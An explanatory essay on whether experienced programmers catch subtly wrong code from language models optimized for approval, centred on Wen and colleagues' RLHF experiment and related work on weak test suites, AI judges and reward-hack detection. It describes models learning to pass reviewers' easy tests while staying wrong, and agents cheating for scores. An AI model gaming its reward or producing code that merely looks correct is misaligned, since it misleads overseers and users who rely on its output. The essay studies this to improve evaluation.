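# Whether skilled programmers catch subtly wrong code from models optimized for approval

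## What it means to judge code and to train a model for approval

In code review, a person checks a program before anyone relies on it. Language models, which produce text and code by predicting what comes next, now write many of the programs that reviewers see. Developers train these models partly on human ratings of their output. If people reward a model for code that looks right to them, the code's appearance may improve faster than its correctness, and reviewers would then miss more faults.

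Suppose a programmer has ten minutes to review a problem statement and a program that a model wrote to solve it. She can read the program and run tests that she writes herself. Every test she thinks of passes, but she must still decide whether the program is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put experienced Python programmers in roughly this position in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

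Subtly wrong code runs and handles the inputs most people would try, but fails on others, so a reviewer can miss the error. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The function should take a Python dictionary (a structure that pairs keys with values) and return True if the keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings, and False otherwise. The model's version looks at the first key. If that key is in lower case, the function checks that the others are too; if not, it checks that every key is in upper case. A reviewer might try the keys "a" and "b", then "A" and "B", then a mixture, then an empty dictionary, and get four correct answers. But a Python key can also be a number, which has no letter case, and the function crashes on the keys "a" and 5 when it should return False.

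### Reading, tracing and testing

A reviewer can read a program top-down, from its purpose to the details, or bottom-up, from single lines to a guess at what they achieve together. Most reviewers mix the two. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews of real software changes. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer gathered context from the title, description and discussion before turning to the code. Reviewers read small changes from top to bottom and broke larger ones into pieces or sorted them by difficulty. Throughout, they compared the code with a solution they had expected or one they thought ideal. This is efficient, but it presumably gives them little reason to pause over code that resembles the expected solution.

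Tracing means choosing an input and working out by hand what the program does with it. It is slow, but it finds errors that tests miss. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with model-written ones and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, passed the test suite in 124 cases, more than either of the other two models. The researchers then inspected all 212 changes by hand, tracing the inputs that trigger the bugs, and found incorrect code that had passed the tests.

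A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the code, but she does have to work out the right answer herself. Reviewers ran something themselves in only four of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed. When a proposed change, or PR, was very large, some reviewers looked at it only superficially and relied on the project's automatic test run, or CI. One explained, "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI."

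The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that a tester can check every input of a function that has only finitely many, and that tests do show whether the code works on the inputs they cover. Neither point helps a reviewer much in ten minutes, because a function that takes ten whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 has 10³⁰ possible inputs.

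Suppose a wrong program fails on a share *p* of its inputs and a reviewer tests it on *k* inputs drawn at random. All of her tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If the program fails on 5% of inputs, three tests miss the fault 86% of the time, and thirty tests miss it about 21% of the time. In practice, people pick inputs small enough to solve in their heads instead of drawing them at random, and these tests will not reveal a fault in how the program handles large or odd inputs.

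Benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which researchers score models, also have too few tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) counts an average of 7.7 tests per problem in one popular set and 3 in another, and cites a 15% fall in the pass rate when researchers supplied 80 times as many tests. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model's score dropped as the number of tests grew. Even careful manual testing can miss errors. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, wrote post-conditions, which are formal statements of what must hold of a program's output. Of those that passed human-written tests exercising every branch of the code, 9.6% failed once the researchers added automatically generated tests. This figure does not carry over directly to whole programs.

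### Inserted and emergent bugs

Researchers who study code reviewers need wrong code to show them. They can either add faults to working code on purpose (inserted bugs) or collect faults that a model produced while trying to solve a task (emergent bugs).

When experimenters insert a bug, they know where it is and can score reviewers on whether they find it. Ideally, the rest of the code is sound. An emergent bug may not be confined to one place. Gao and colleagues reprint a second program, which should find the fewest changes that turn a list of numbers into an alternating one. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer for a long list from the answers for shorter ones, but in a way that does not fit the problem. One starting value is also wrong, but correcting it would not fix the method. The program runs normally but returns wrong numbers.

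Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of emergent bugs. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, which cover crashes, slowness and code that is hard to maintain. Gao and colleagues also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors easy to deal with. Misunderstood requirements, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (unusual inputs at the limits of what a program must handle) were harder to diagnose.

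A result about one kind of bug may not hold for the other. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* reports that automatic test suites built mostly from model-generated material missed bugs in human-written code much more often than they missed model errors. This evidence is indirect, because the human bugs were not necessarily planted and the checkers were not people, but it suggests that a checker can be good at catching one kind of bug and poor at catching another.

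### Three rewards that can come apart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known method for training a model on people's judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. Developers first take a model that merely continues text and train it on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score. In the last step the first model writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. What the algorithm maximizes is usually

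*r* − λ*D*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and λ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what developers want.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on generated code. For programming, this removes the problem only to the extent that the tests are thorough. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests is still learning to satisfy a limited checker, so the term "approval-optimized model" fits it too.

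Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for a model's output. The oracle reward, *R*\*, measures what developers actually want, which for a program is correctness. The human reward, *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ, is the judgment of one person with limited time. The training reward, *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ, approximates that judgment automatically, because asking a person to judge every output during training is impractical. In their programming experiment, a program earned the oracle reward by passing all of the problem's tests, 34 on average, and the training reward by passing the two simplest.

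Tests only approximate whether code is correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) mentions a few wrong programs that passed the benchmark's tests but that the model judge had correctly rejected.

Training raises *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ, and this can raise *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ even if *R*\* does not rise. Suppose reviewers give a program credit for passing a couple of easy tests, and the training reward imitates them. Correct programs pass those tests, but so do some wrong ones. Training moves the model towards programs that pass, and on a hard problem it is far easier to handle the simple inputs than to handle all of them. Much of the gain in training reward can therefore come from wrong programs that used to fail the easy tests and now pass them. A reviewer who relies on similar tests then approves more programs, though the number of correct ones may not have changed.

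Lambert calls the general phenomenon over-optimization, in which the training score keeps climbing while real quality rises, peaks and then declines. He distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized model does get better at what it is scored on, but the score was the wrong target. The idea goes back to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

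However, a model that over-optimizes the proxy will not necessarily fool people. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because the reward model happens to score them highly, and no human reader would fall for that. Wen and colleagues point out that the model never observes *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ during training, so a trick that works on the proxy must also work on people before it can mislead them. This is plausible because people and the proxy share blind spots, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval of programs rose while correctness barely changed.

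### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer can accept wrong code or reject correct code, and counting these mistakes together hides how often the reviewer accepts wrong code, which matters most for this question. In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 programs from a model before approval training and 100 from the same model afterwards, and 40 programs in each batch are correct.

| Out of 100 programs | Before training | After training |
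|---|---|---|
| Correct, and she approves | 36 | 36 |
| Correct, but she rejects | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, but she approves | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong, and she rejects | 48 | 30 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong programs she approves. It rises from 12 of 60 (20%) before training to 30 of 60 (50%) after. The false alarm rate is the share of correct programs she rejects, which stays at 4 of 40 (10%). Her overall error rate is the share of all 100 programs she misjudges, which rises from 16% to 34%. The detection gap is the rise in the miss rate, here 30 percentage points. Her approvals rise from 48 to 66, so someone who looked only at approvals would conclude that the model had improved.

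The overall error rate also depends on how good the model is. A reviewer who approves everything from a model that is right 90% of the time has an error rate of only 10% but a miss rate of 100%. To compare results before and after training on the same problems, Wen and colleagues compute the miss rate only on problems that the model got wrong both times. (Their printed formulas for the error rate and the miss rate contain the training reward where the wording clearly refers to human judgement.) They also count "unsure" as a rejection, so a reviewer who gives that answer about a wrong program does not add to the miss rate.

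"False positive" has two opposite meanings in this research. Wen and colleagues, *OJBench* and the study of model judges use it for a wrong program that a reviewer accepts. In bug finding, it usually means a reported bug that does not exist. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) follows the bug-finding convention. Of the wrong answers it analyses, 1,069 are "false negatives", in which a model judged faulty code to be correct, and 148 are "false positives", in which a model reported an error that did not exist. A reader who applied the first convention would wrongly conclude that the models' most common mistake was rejecting correct code. Calling an accepted bug a "miss" and a reported bug that does not exist a "false alarm" avoids this confusion.

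### Four things called skill

Would a more skilled reviewer miss less? That depends on what skill means, and researchers use the word for at least four different things.

Years of experience are the easiest measure of skill to record, but they are a rough guide at best. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues looked for people who had at least ten years of reviewing experience or whose colleagues recommended them as great reviewers. One of the recommended reviewers had been programming for three years and reviewing for two. Measured ability is how well someone does on programs whose correctness the researchers already know. It is the most direct sense of "skilled", but it takes more work to establish because somebody has to build and run the test.

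Reviewers also differ in how well they know the domain or the particular code. One reviewer in *Code Review Comprehension* moved through a change almost without pausing because she oversaw every change to that project, but she said something completely new could take her an hour. Developers in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of the order in which reviewers read files, also found changes easier to understand when they owned the files or knew them well. These reports describe how easy the code was to review, not whether reviewers found more faults. Such knowledge also helps little with a new solution to an algorithmic puzzle, where knowing algorithms matters instead.

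Designing tests is a separate skill, and apparently a hard one. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, assembled a benchmark of wrong programs chosen to fail in independent ways. The best automatic test-generation methods they tried exposed only 60% of them, with no human score for comparison. A reviewer with this skill would have caught the error in the dictionary function by trying a number as a key. That test doesn't take decades of Python experience, but it does take the habit of trying inputs the program's author may not have considered, which a long career does not guarantee. Wen and colleagues recruited only experienced Python programmers, and they list among their limitations that they did not study reviewers of varying capability.

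## Ten programmers judging code before and after approval training

The most direct evidence on whether approval training makes wrong code harder to catch comes from the programming half of a study by Wen and colleagues, which also covered questions about long stories. They trained a model to satisfy a simple imitation of a human reviewer, then had ten programmers judge programs it wrote before and after that training. The study dates from 2024 and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which was small even then, and it was a weak coder by today's standards. Even so, the programmers accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs that were used to measure the miss rate.

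### A reward for passing two easy tests

The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles. Each puzzle has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests that people wrote without a time limit. In one puzzle, a novice programmer is buying books, each of which has a price and raises his understanding of several algorithms by stated amounts. The program must find the least he can spend to bring his understanding of every algorithm up to a given level, or determine that he can't reach it. A program that always buys the cheapest book next might give the right answer on many small examples and still be wrong. A reviewer can work out the answer in her head for two books and one algorithm, but probably not for a dozen books.

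Wen and colleagues made the "before" model by training DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an openly available model for writing code, to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems to get the "after" model. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much each update changes the model.

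PPO needs a score for every program the model writes. In ordinary RLHF a reward model supplies it, but Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train one, so they ran a pilot study to see how their reviewers worked. The reviewers relied heavily on small tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program and avoiding complex inputs such as large numbers or long strings. Wen and colleagues based their two-test rule on this habit. It gives a program 1 if it passes the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. To find the simplest tests, they had the "before" model write many programs and counted how many passed each test. An average problem had 34 tests, so a program could fail the other 32 and still earn the full reward.

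Nobody rated any programs during this training, so it counts as RLHF only in a loose sense. Wen and colleagues later compared the rule with the reviewers' verdicts using the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they move together perfectly. The rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between two reviewers' verdicts. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at 0.49, so the reviewers' approval followed the two easy tests more closely than it followed correctness.

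These correlations also suggest that the reviewers made many of the same mistakes. If two reviewers' errors were unrelated once we know whether a program is correct, their verdicts would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, but the actual correlation was 0.63. Some programs evidently looked right or wrong to most reviewers regardless of whether they were. A second reviewer of the same kind would then catch fewer of the first one's misses than a reviewer whose errors were independent.

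The rule came from these reviewers' own habits, so the experiment tests what happens when a model optimizes against one weakness, their reliance on a few small tests. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings might also learn other preferences, or learn this one less precisely. Training did not use the reviewers' actual tests, however.

### The reviewers and their task

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mostly university students of computer science or electronic engineering. All were experienced in Python, and some had taken part in competitive programming, where contestants solve puzzles much like those in APPS. Each first judged ten practice programs. The researchers read their verdicts, reasons and tests, and dropped anyone who cheated or was very careless. Some had submitted answers that read like ChatGPT's, and others had written tests in the wrong input format and then blamed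 the program for failing them.

The ten programmers who remained after screening were competent and had shown that they took the work seriously, so an unscreened group would probably have missed more errors. Most of the ten were students, so the results may not carry over to engineers who have reviewed other people's code for years.

Reviewers had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying, so they could not easily paste the code into a chatbot. They did not know which model had written each program. The researchers assigned problems at random and never gave a reviewer the same problem twice, because earlier work on a problem might help the reviewer judge the second program.

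The reviewer then chose one of five answers: wrong with 100% or 75% confidence, unsure, or correct with 75% or 100% confidence. Only the last two counted as approval. Her pay depended on the answer:

| Answer | Pay if the verdict is right | Pay if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this scheme, a reviewer maximizes her average pay by always claiming full confidence. Suppose she believes her verdict has probability *q* of being right. Claiming full confidence earns her 9*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 8*q* dollars on average, and claiming 75% earns her 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*. Full confidence pays better whenever *q* is above one in six, and *q* is never below one half because she can always pick the verdict she thinks more likely. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they caution against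 reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

The pay may also have raised the miss rate by encouraging reviewers to guess when they would otherwise have said they were unsure, since each guess of "correct" about a wrong program counted as a miss. But the same pay applied to both models' programs, so it should have affected the two miss rates more than the gap between them. Reviewers earned as much for recognizing a correct program as for catching a wrong one. They might have been stricter in a workplace where missing a fault is much worse than rechecking a correct program.

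### What changed after training

Reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after training, although the share of correct programs barely rose.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.4 points |
| Miss rate, where both models were wrong | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds | +18 seconds |

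The miss rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues report this in their abstract as "18.3%", which a reader could take for a relative increase. The relative increase was 62%, since the miss rate before training was 29.6%.

The published figures indicate that nearly all of the added error came from reviewers approving wrong programs, rather than from a general decline in judgment. The share of programs that reviewers approve equals the share that is correct, minus the correct ones they reject, plus the wrong ones they approve. Their error rate is the sum of those wrong rejections and wrong approvals. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. If correctness stayed flat, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections by almost nothing. If correctness rose by 2 points, the increases were about 13 and 1.

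Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), who criticize the experiment's training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tested the released "before" model and found that it solved 35% of the APPS problems, close to the original result. Someone who rejected every program from such a model without reading it would be wrong 35% of the time. The actual reviewers did slightly better than that on code from the model before training, with an error rate of 31.3%, and clearly worse on code from the trained model, at 45.7%. The reviewers could not have known that rejecting everything would work well, because the researchers deliberately showed them a more even mix of right and wrong programs and reweighted the results afterwards. But on hard problems, with ten minutes for each, their approval of the trained model's code was weak evidence that it was correct.

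Lack of effort probably does not explain the decline. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, with slightly more variety. But the average time was already close to the 600-second limit, so it had little room to rise, and these figures don't show whether more time would have helped.

The reviewers kept some of their doubts. After approval training, they marked more of the wrong programs as correct, but the increase was mainly at 75% confidence and smaller at 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that people knew the problems were difficult and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. This caution cost them money under the pay scheme, so it was more likely to be sincere. A team could send every hesitant approval to a second reviewer, although some of those programs would be correct, and the second reviewer might well miss the same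 bugs as the first.

According to Wen and colleagues, reviewers missed more wrong programs after approval training because those programs passed the reviewers' own tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first.

### How much ten reviewers can establish

The miss rate is based on a fairly small number of programs. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems. On 200 of these, the two models were either both right or both wrong, and the researchers kept the two groups balanced. The miss rate covers the roughly 100 problems that both models failed, with one wrong program from each model. It excludes the other 50 problems, which only one model solved.

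The main finding is that the programmers missed wrong code in about 30 of 100 judgements before the model's approval training and about 48 of 100 after it. Neither published rate is a whole number out of 100, so the actual totals must have differed somewhat from 100. If we treat all 200 judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to about 32 points. An effect of zero looks unlikely, but the data are consistent with either a modest effect or a very large one. The interval is only rough, because the same ten people made all the judgements, which could widen it, and the two models faced the same problems, which could narrow it.

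Wen and colleagues compared each reviewer's error rate on the two models' programs to check whether a few gullible reviewers had produced the whole effect. The rate rose for nine of the ten reviewers. A paired t-test of whether the average rise across reviewers could plausibly be zero gave *p* = 0.049, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. If the average rise was close to the overall 14.4 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from barely above zero to about 29 points.

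A cruder calculation is more favourable. If each reviewer's error rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more of the ten would have moved in the same direction only about 2% of the time. The direction of the change was fairly consistent, but its size varied greatly between reviewers. Much of that variation may be noise. If the reviewers shared the work equally, each judged about 25 programs from each model, and chance alone would typically move one person's difference by about 14 points. Both calculations concern the overall error rate, and Wen and colleagues do not give a similar reviewer-by-reviewer test for the miss rate. Reviewers also judged only one model trained with this reward, so we can't tell from the data how much the result would vary between training runs.

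The APPS tests, which were used to decide whether a program was correct, are also far from complete. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass them are wrong. That share must depend on whose programs are checked, so it can't simply be applied to this experiment. But if even a fraction of the "correct" programs here had hidden faults, some reviewers were marked wrong for rightly rejecting them, and others were given credit for approving faulty code.

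This weakness undermines the overall error rate more than the miss rate. The miss rate is based on roughly 100 pairs of wrong programs, most of which should be correctly labeled, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong even if the other tests are incomplete. The finding that correctness barely changed is less certain. About as many programs passed the APPS tests as before, but a stricter set of tests might have shown that correctness rose or fell.

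Wen and colleagues did not vary the reviewers' skill, a limitation they acknowledge, so the experiment also can't show whether better programmers would have resisted the effect. They recommend repeating the work with less and more capable people. They do not report separate results for the reviewers with a background in competitive programming, and with ten people in total, such a split would have compared two very small groups. The study does show that the miss rate rose even though the reviewers had solid Python experience, had been screened, could run the code and had a cash incentive.

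Everyone also had the same ten-minute limit, so the effects of skill and time can't be separated. A strong programmer who needs six minutes to understand a puzzle has four left to look for faults, while a weaker one may have none. Skill might therefore help by saving time, even if it does not make programmers more suspicious of code that passes their tests.

### Training on all the tests instead

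Reinforcement learning might make code harder to judge regardless of the reward, for example by changing the model's style. To check this, Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the oracle reward, which requires a program to pass every test. The reviewers then judged programs for a random 160 of the original 250 problems.

This time correctness rose. Approval and the miss rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. On the programming task, reviewers also became more confident, and their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

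The contrast makes sense because only the two-test rule rewards wrong programs for handling easy inputs. Under the oracle reward, a program that passes 33 of 34 tests scores the same as one that crashes immediately, so training doesn't directly reward better performance on easy inputs unless the program also gets everything else right.

The control makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself caused the detection gap. The rise in correctness also indicates that the training code worked. But the control relies on the same imperfect tests as the main comparison and covers fewer problems, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its exact size. It suggests that developers could reduce the problem by rewarding code based on far more thorough tests than a hurried reviewer would write. Wen and colleagues compared only the two extremes, so it is unclear whether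 moderately better tests would bring most of the benefit.

### Attempts to follow up

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human comparison on code by late 2026. Wen and colleagues released the trained model on a page titled *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so another group could give its programs to professional engineers, or give its reviewers an hour. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll came closest to a repeat. They confirmed the starting model's accuracy and found that the training setup cut off many of the longer problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the human experiments.

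*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies part of the process without human reviewers. It compares models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on ordinary test suites that accept some wrong programs with models trained on hardened versions of the same suites. In an analysis fixed in advance, the models trained on hardened tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the unseen problems after 400 training steps, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a weak reward can leave correctness roughly unchanged. But correctness scores don't measure whether the remaining wrong programs had become more convincing, which only a test with reviewers could determine.

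Some of this work used AI judges in place of people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three language models judged wrong programs and accepted 25.7%, 44.5% and 60.0% of them. 16.4% of the programs were accepted by all three, 2.38 times the share expected if their errors had been independent. The researchers also trained models against such judges, then tried stricter judges on the wrong answers this produced. A larger judge from the same family still accepted 77% of them. The pattern resembles the human result in that the judges miss many of the same errors, and training against one judge produces errors that others also miss.

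However, AI judges can fail in ways that people would not. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) generated new answers from two trained code models, one rewarded by tests and the other by an AI judge. Both models produced many answers that were not valid code, and an AI judge still gave those answers high scores. Any of Wen and colleagues' reviewers who ran such a program would have seen an error message within seconds. Miss rates for judges that only read code are therefore a poor guide to miss rates for people who can run it.

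In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers who use coding agents every day examined records of such agents at work, including some in which the agent cheated to get a high score. They marked whether each record was realistic and whether it contained cheating, and they accepted about 81% of the records. But their verdicts decided which records went into the final collection of 517, so there was no separate answer key to score them against. Nobody compared a model's code before and after training.

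## How the wrong programs got past the reviewers

Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' verdicts and written reasons to find out why the trained model's mistakes were harder to catch. They explain that the wrong programs passed the tests reviewers wrote, had a structure that was harder to follow, and contained fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first.

### Two wrong answers to one puzzle

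One pair of programs from the study shows the first two mechanisms together. The puzzle gives the heights of a row of points spaced one unit apart. The program must decide whether two separate parallel lines can cover all the points, with each line touching at least one. The answer is yes for heights 0, 1, 0, 1, since one horizontal line covers the low points and another covers the high ones. The answer is no for heights 1, 2, 3, because all three points lie on the same slanted line, leaving none for a second line.

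The program from the model before approval training sorts the heights from lowest to highest and then checks a short list of cases. It outputs yes if some heights are negative and others positive. If all are positive, it compares the two lowest, and if all are negative, it compares the two highest. In every other case it outputs no. Reviewers could see from this layout, without running the program, that it left out a condition. The code also shows a deeper fault. Sorting discards the points' original order, so the program must give the same answer for 1, 2, 3 as for 1, 3, 2, even though two parallel lines can cover only the second set.

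The trained model's program keeps the points in order. If there are exactly three, it immediately outputs yes. If the first two heights are equal, or the last two are, it outputs no. Otherwise it goes through the row with two markers, `l` and `r`, changes them as the heights rise and fall, and stops and outputs no at certain combinations. To follow it, a reader has to track both markers through six branches inside a loop, and the names don't indicate what the markers stand for. Reviewers instead wrote three tests, and the program passed all of them.

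Tracing the code suggests how the program could get past reviewers. The puzzle requires at least three points, so three-point inputs are the quickest to write and solve by hand. If the three points aren't in a straight line, the correct answer is always yes, because one line can pass through any two of them and a parallel line through the third. The program automatically answers yes to three-point inputs, so it is wrong only when the points are in a straight line. For four points at heights 0, 1, 0, 1, it wrongly answers no. It passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests for this puzzle, while the program that reviewers rejected on sight passed 58.1%.

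### Passing the reviewer's own tests

Wen and colleagues report that the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first one. For four puzzles, they also give each program's score on the benchmark's tests.

| Puzzle | Earlier model's program | Trained model's program | Reviewer tests that the trained model's program passed |
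|---|---|---|---|
| Words inside and outside brackets | 0.0% | 26.8% | All four |
| Winter tyres | 34.2% | 44.7% | All three |
| Stretches that sum to zero | 58.3% | 26.8% | All |
| Two parallel lines | 58.1% | 32.6% | All three |

The trained model's program did better on the benchmark in two of these cases and worse in the other two, so a general improvement can't explain why it did so well on the reviewers' tests. The parallel-lines program would pass three tests drawn at random from the benchmark only about 3% of the time, and the brackets program would pass four about 0.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues picked these cases because the programs got past the reviewers, so some luck is to be expected. But probabilities this low suggest that the reviewers' tests were much easier than the benchmark's, or very similar to one another, or both.

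Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation fits the cases equally well. Training rewarded the model for handling the two simplest inputs available for each problem, and the reviewers also wrote simple inputs. A wrong program can pass review because of this overlap, even if nothing in the model represents reviewers or their tests.

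Small, ordinary tests could have exposed some of these programs. In the brackets puzzle, the program must report the length of the longest word outside brackets and the number of words inside them. The trained model's program records a word's length only when it reaches an underscore after the word, so for a text containing only one word, it reports a longest length of zero. After four successful tests, the reviewer was fully confident that this program was correct.

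The sum-to-zero puzzle is similar. It gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks whether the list can be rearranged so that a certain stretch adds up to zero. For the list 1, −1 and the stretch that covers both numbers, the answer is yes. The trained model's program answers no for every stretch that reaches the end of the list, so it gets this case wrong. It could have passed every test only if no test combined such a stretch with a correct answer of yes, or if the reviewer misjudged what the output should be. A tester who deliberately included inputs with both possible answers would have had a much better chance of finding the fault.

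### What a few tests can catch

If a wrong program fails on a share *f* of the inputs that a reviewer tends to write, *k* independent tests catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

The following values are invented, but they show how the reward could undo a reviewer's usual routine.

| Situation | *f* | Chance that three tests catch the program |
|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs, before approval training | 0.5 | 87.5% |
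| Easy inputs, after approval training | 0.1 | 27% |
| Harder inputs, after approval training | 0.6 | 94% |

Before training, three easy tests catch the fault 87.5% of the time. After training teaches the model to handle easy inputs, the same three tests miss the fault nearly three times in four. The reviewer would need about twenty easy tests to get back to 87.5%, but with three harder tests she would do better than she did before training. The last two rows differ only in her choice of inputs, since the program is the same.

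These figures are too optimistic if the tests are not independent, and one person's tests seldom are. A reviewer who tries the parallel-lines program on three different triangles of points has in effect run the same test three times. If all her tests pass or fail together, her chance of catching the error stays at *f* however many she runs.

Luo and colleagues express this idea in linear algebra, using a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. Each cell records whether the program fails the test. The rank of the table is the largest number of independent columns. Once a suite contains that many independent tests, every other column is a combination of theirs. Adding another test wouldn't help distinguish the known error patterns, though it might still expose an error that none of the collected programs contained.

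The value of *f* also varies between programs, and an average hides this variation. Suppose half of a model's wrong programs fail on 60% of a reviewer's inputs and the other half never fail on inputs of that kind. The average *f* is 0.3, so the formula gives a 66% chance of catching a program with three tests, but the true chance is 47%. More tests of the same sort would raise it towards 50% but never above, because the second half of the programs would pass all of them.

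A reviewer who is good at designing tests should do better here, because she can pick inputs that break a plausible wrong solution. For the puzzles above, these could be the shortest text, points in a straight line, or a stretch that touches the end of the list. Writing easy tests faster helps little if the model has already learned to pass them.

However, wrong outputs are harder to recognize when the inputs are harder. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognizes them, but she may not be able to work out the right answer for a dozen points within ten minutes. Someone used to programming contests might write a slow but obviously correct solution and compare the two programs' outputs, but this also takes time. Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers by how well they designed tests, so the benefit of this skill remains a prediction.

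### Weak test suites outside the experiment

Evidence beyond the ten reviewers also shows that small test suites overstate correctness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) demonstrated this early on with a testing framework called EvalPlus. The framework added inputs to HumanEval, a popular collection of short programming tasks. A language model wrote some of the new inputs, and others were made by altering existing ones. The larger suite exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original had missed. The models the paper tested are now obsolete, but later research has found the same weakness in tests of much stronger systems.

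Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, which gives a coding agent (a model that can explore files, edit them and run programs) a real problem report from an open-source project. The agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, which counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for wrong patches that pass by generating tests on which an agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The suspicious patches were then judged by hand. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier results. In a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent built on GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong yet passed the tests. In a study of three systems, 7.8% of the patches that had passed were wrong, and they had passed because of a flaw in how the benchmark ran its checks.

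*UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that 93 experienced engineers had checked by hand. This suggests that skilled reviewers can miss such flaws, but the engineers were checking the overall quality of each task and may not have been looking for tests that were too lenient.

The largest of these counts comes from *SWE-ABS* (2026), which tested 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). In one task, the original test tried only passwords that were text strings. Twenty-five patches made the same mistake of leaving out a step that converts other values to text, and all passed until the researchers added a test with a non-string password.

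*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar gap in a test for a curve-fitting function. The test covered only data in which both variables had missing values, and an incorrect patch passed it. In both examples, the missing test would have been no larger than the existing one and easy to write for anyone who thought of it.

These percentages measure something different from the miss rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, and converting it to a miss rate would require the number of wrong patches that the original tests rejected. These studies also don't compare a model before and after approval training. They do show that passing a limited test suite is weak evidence of correctness, even when professional developers wrote the tests.

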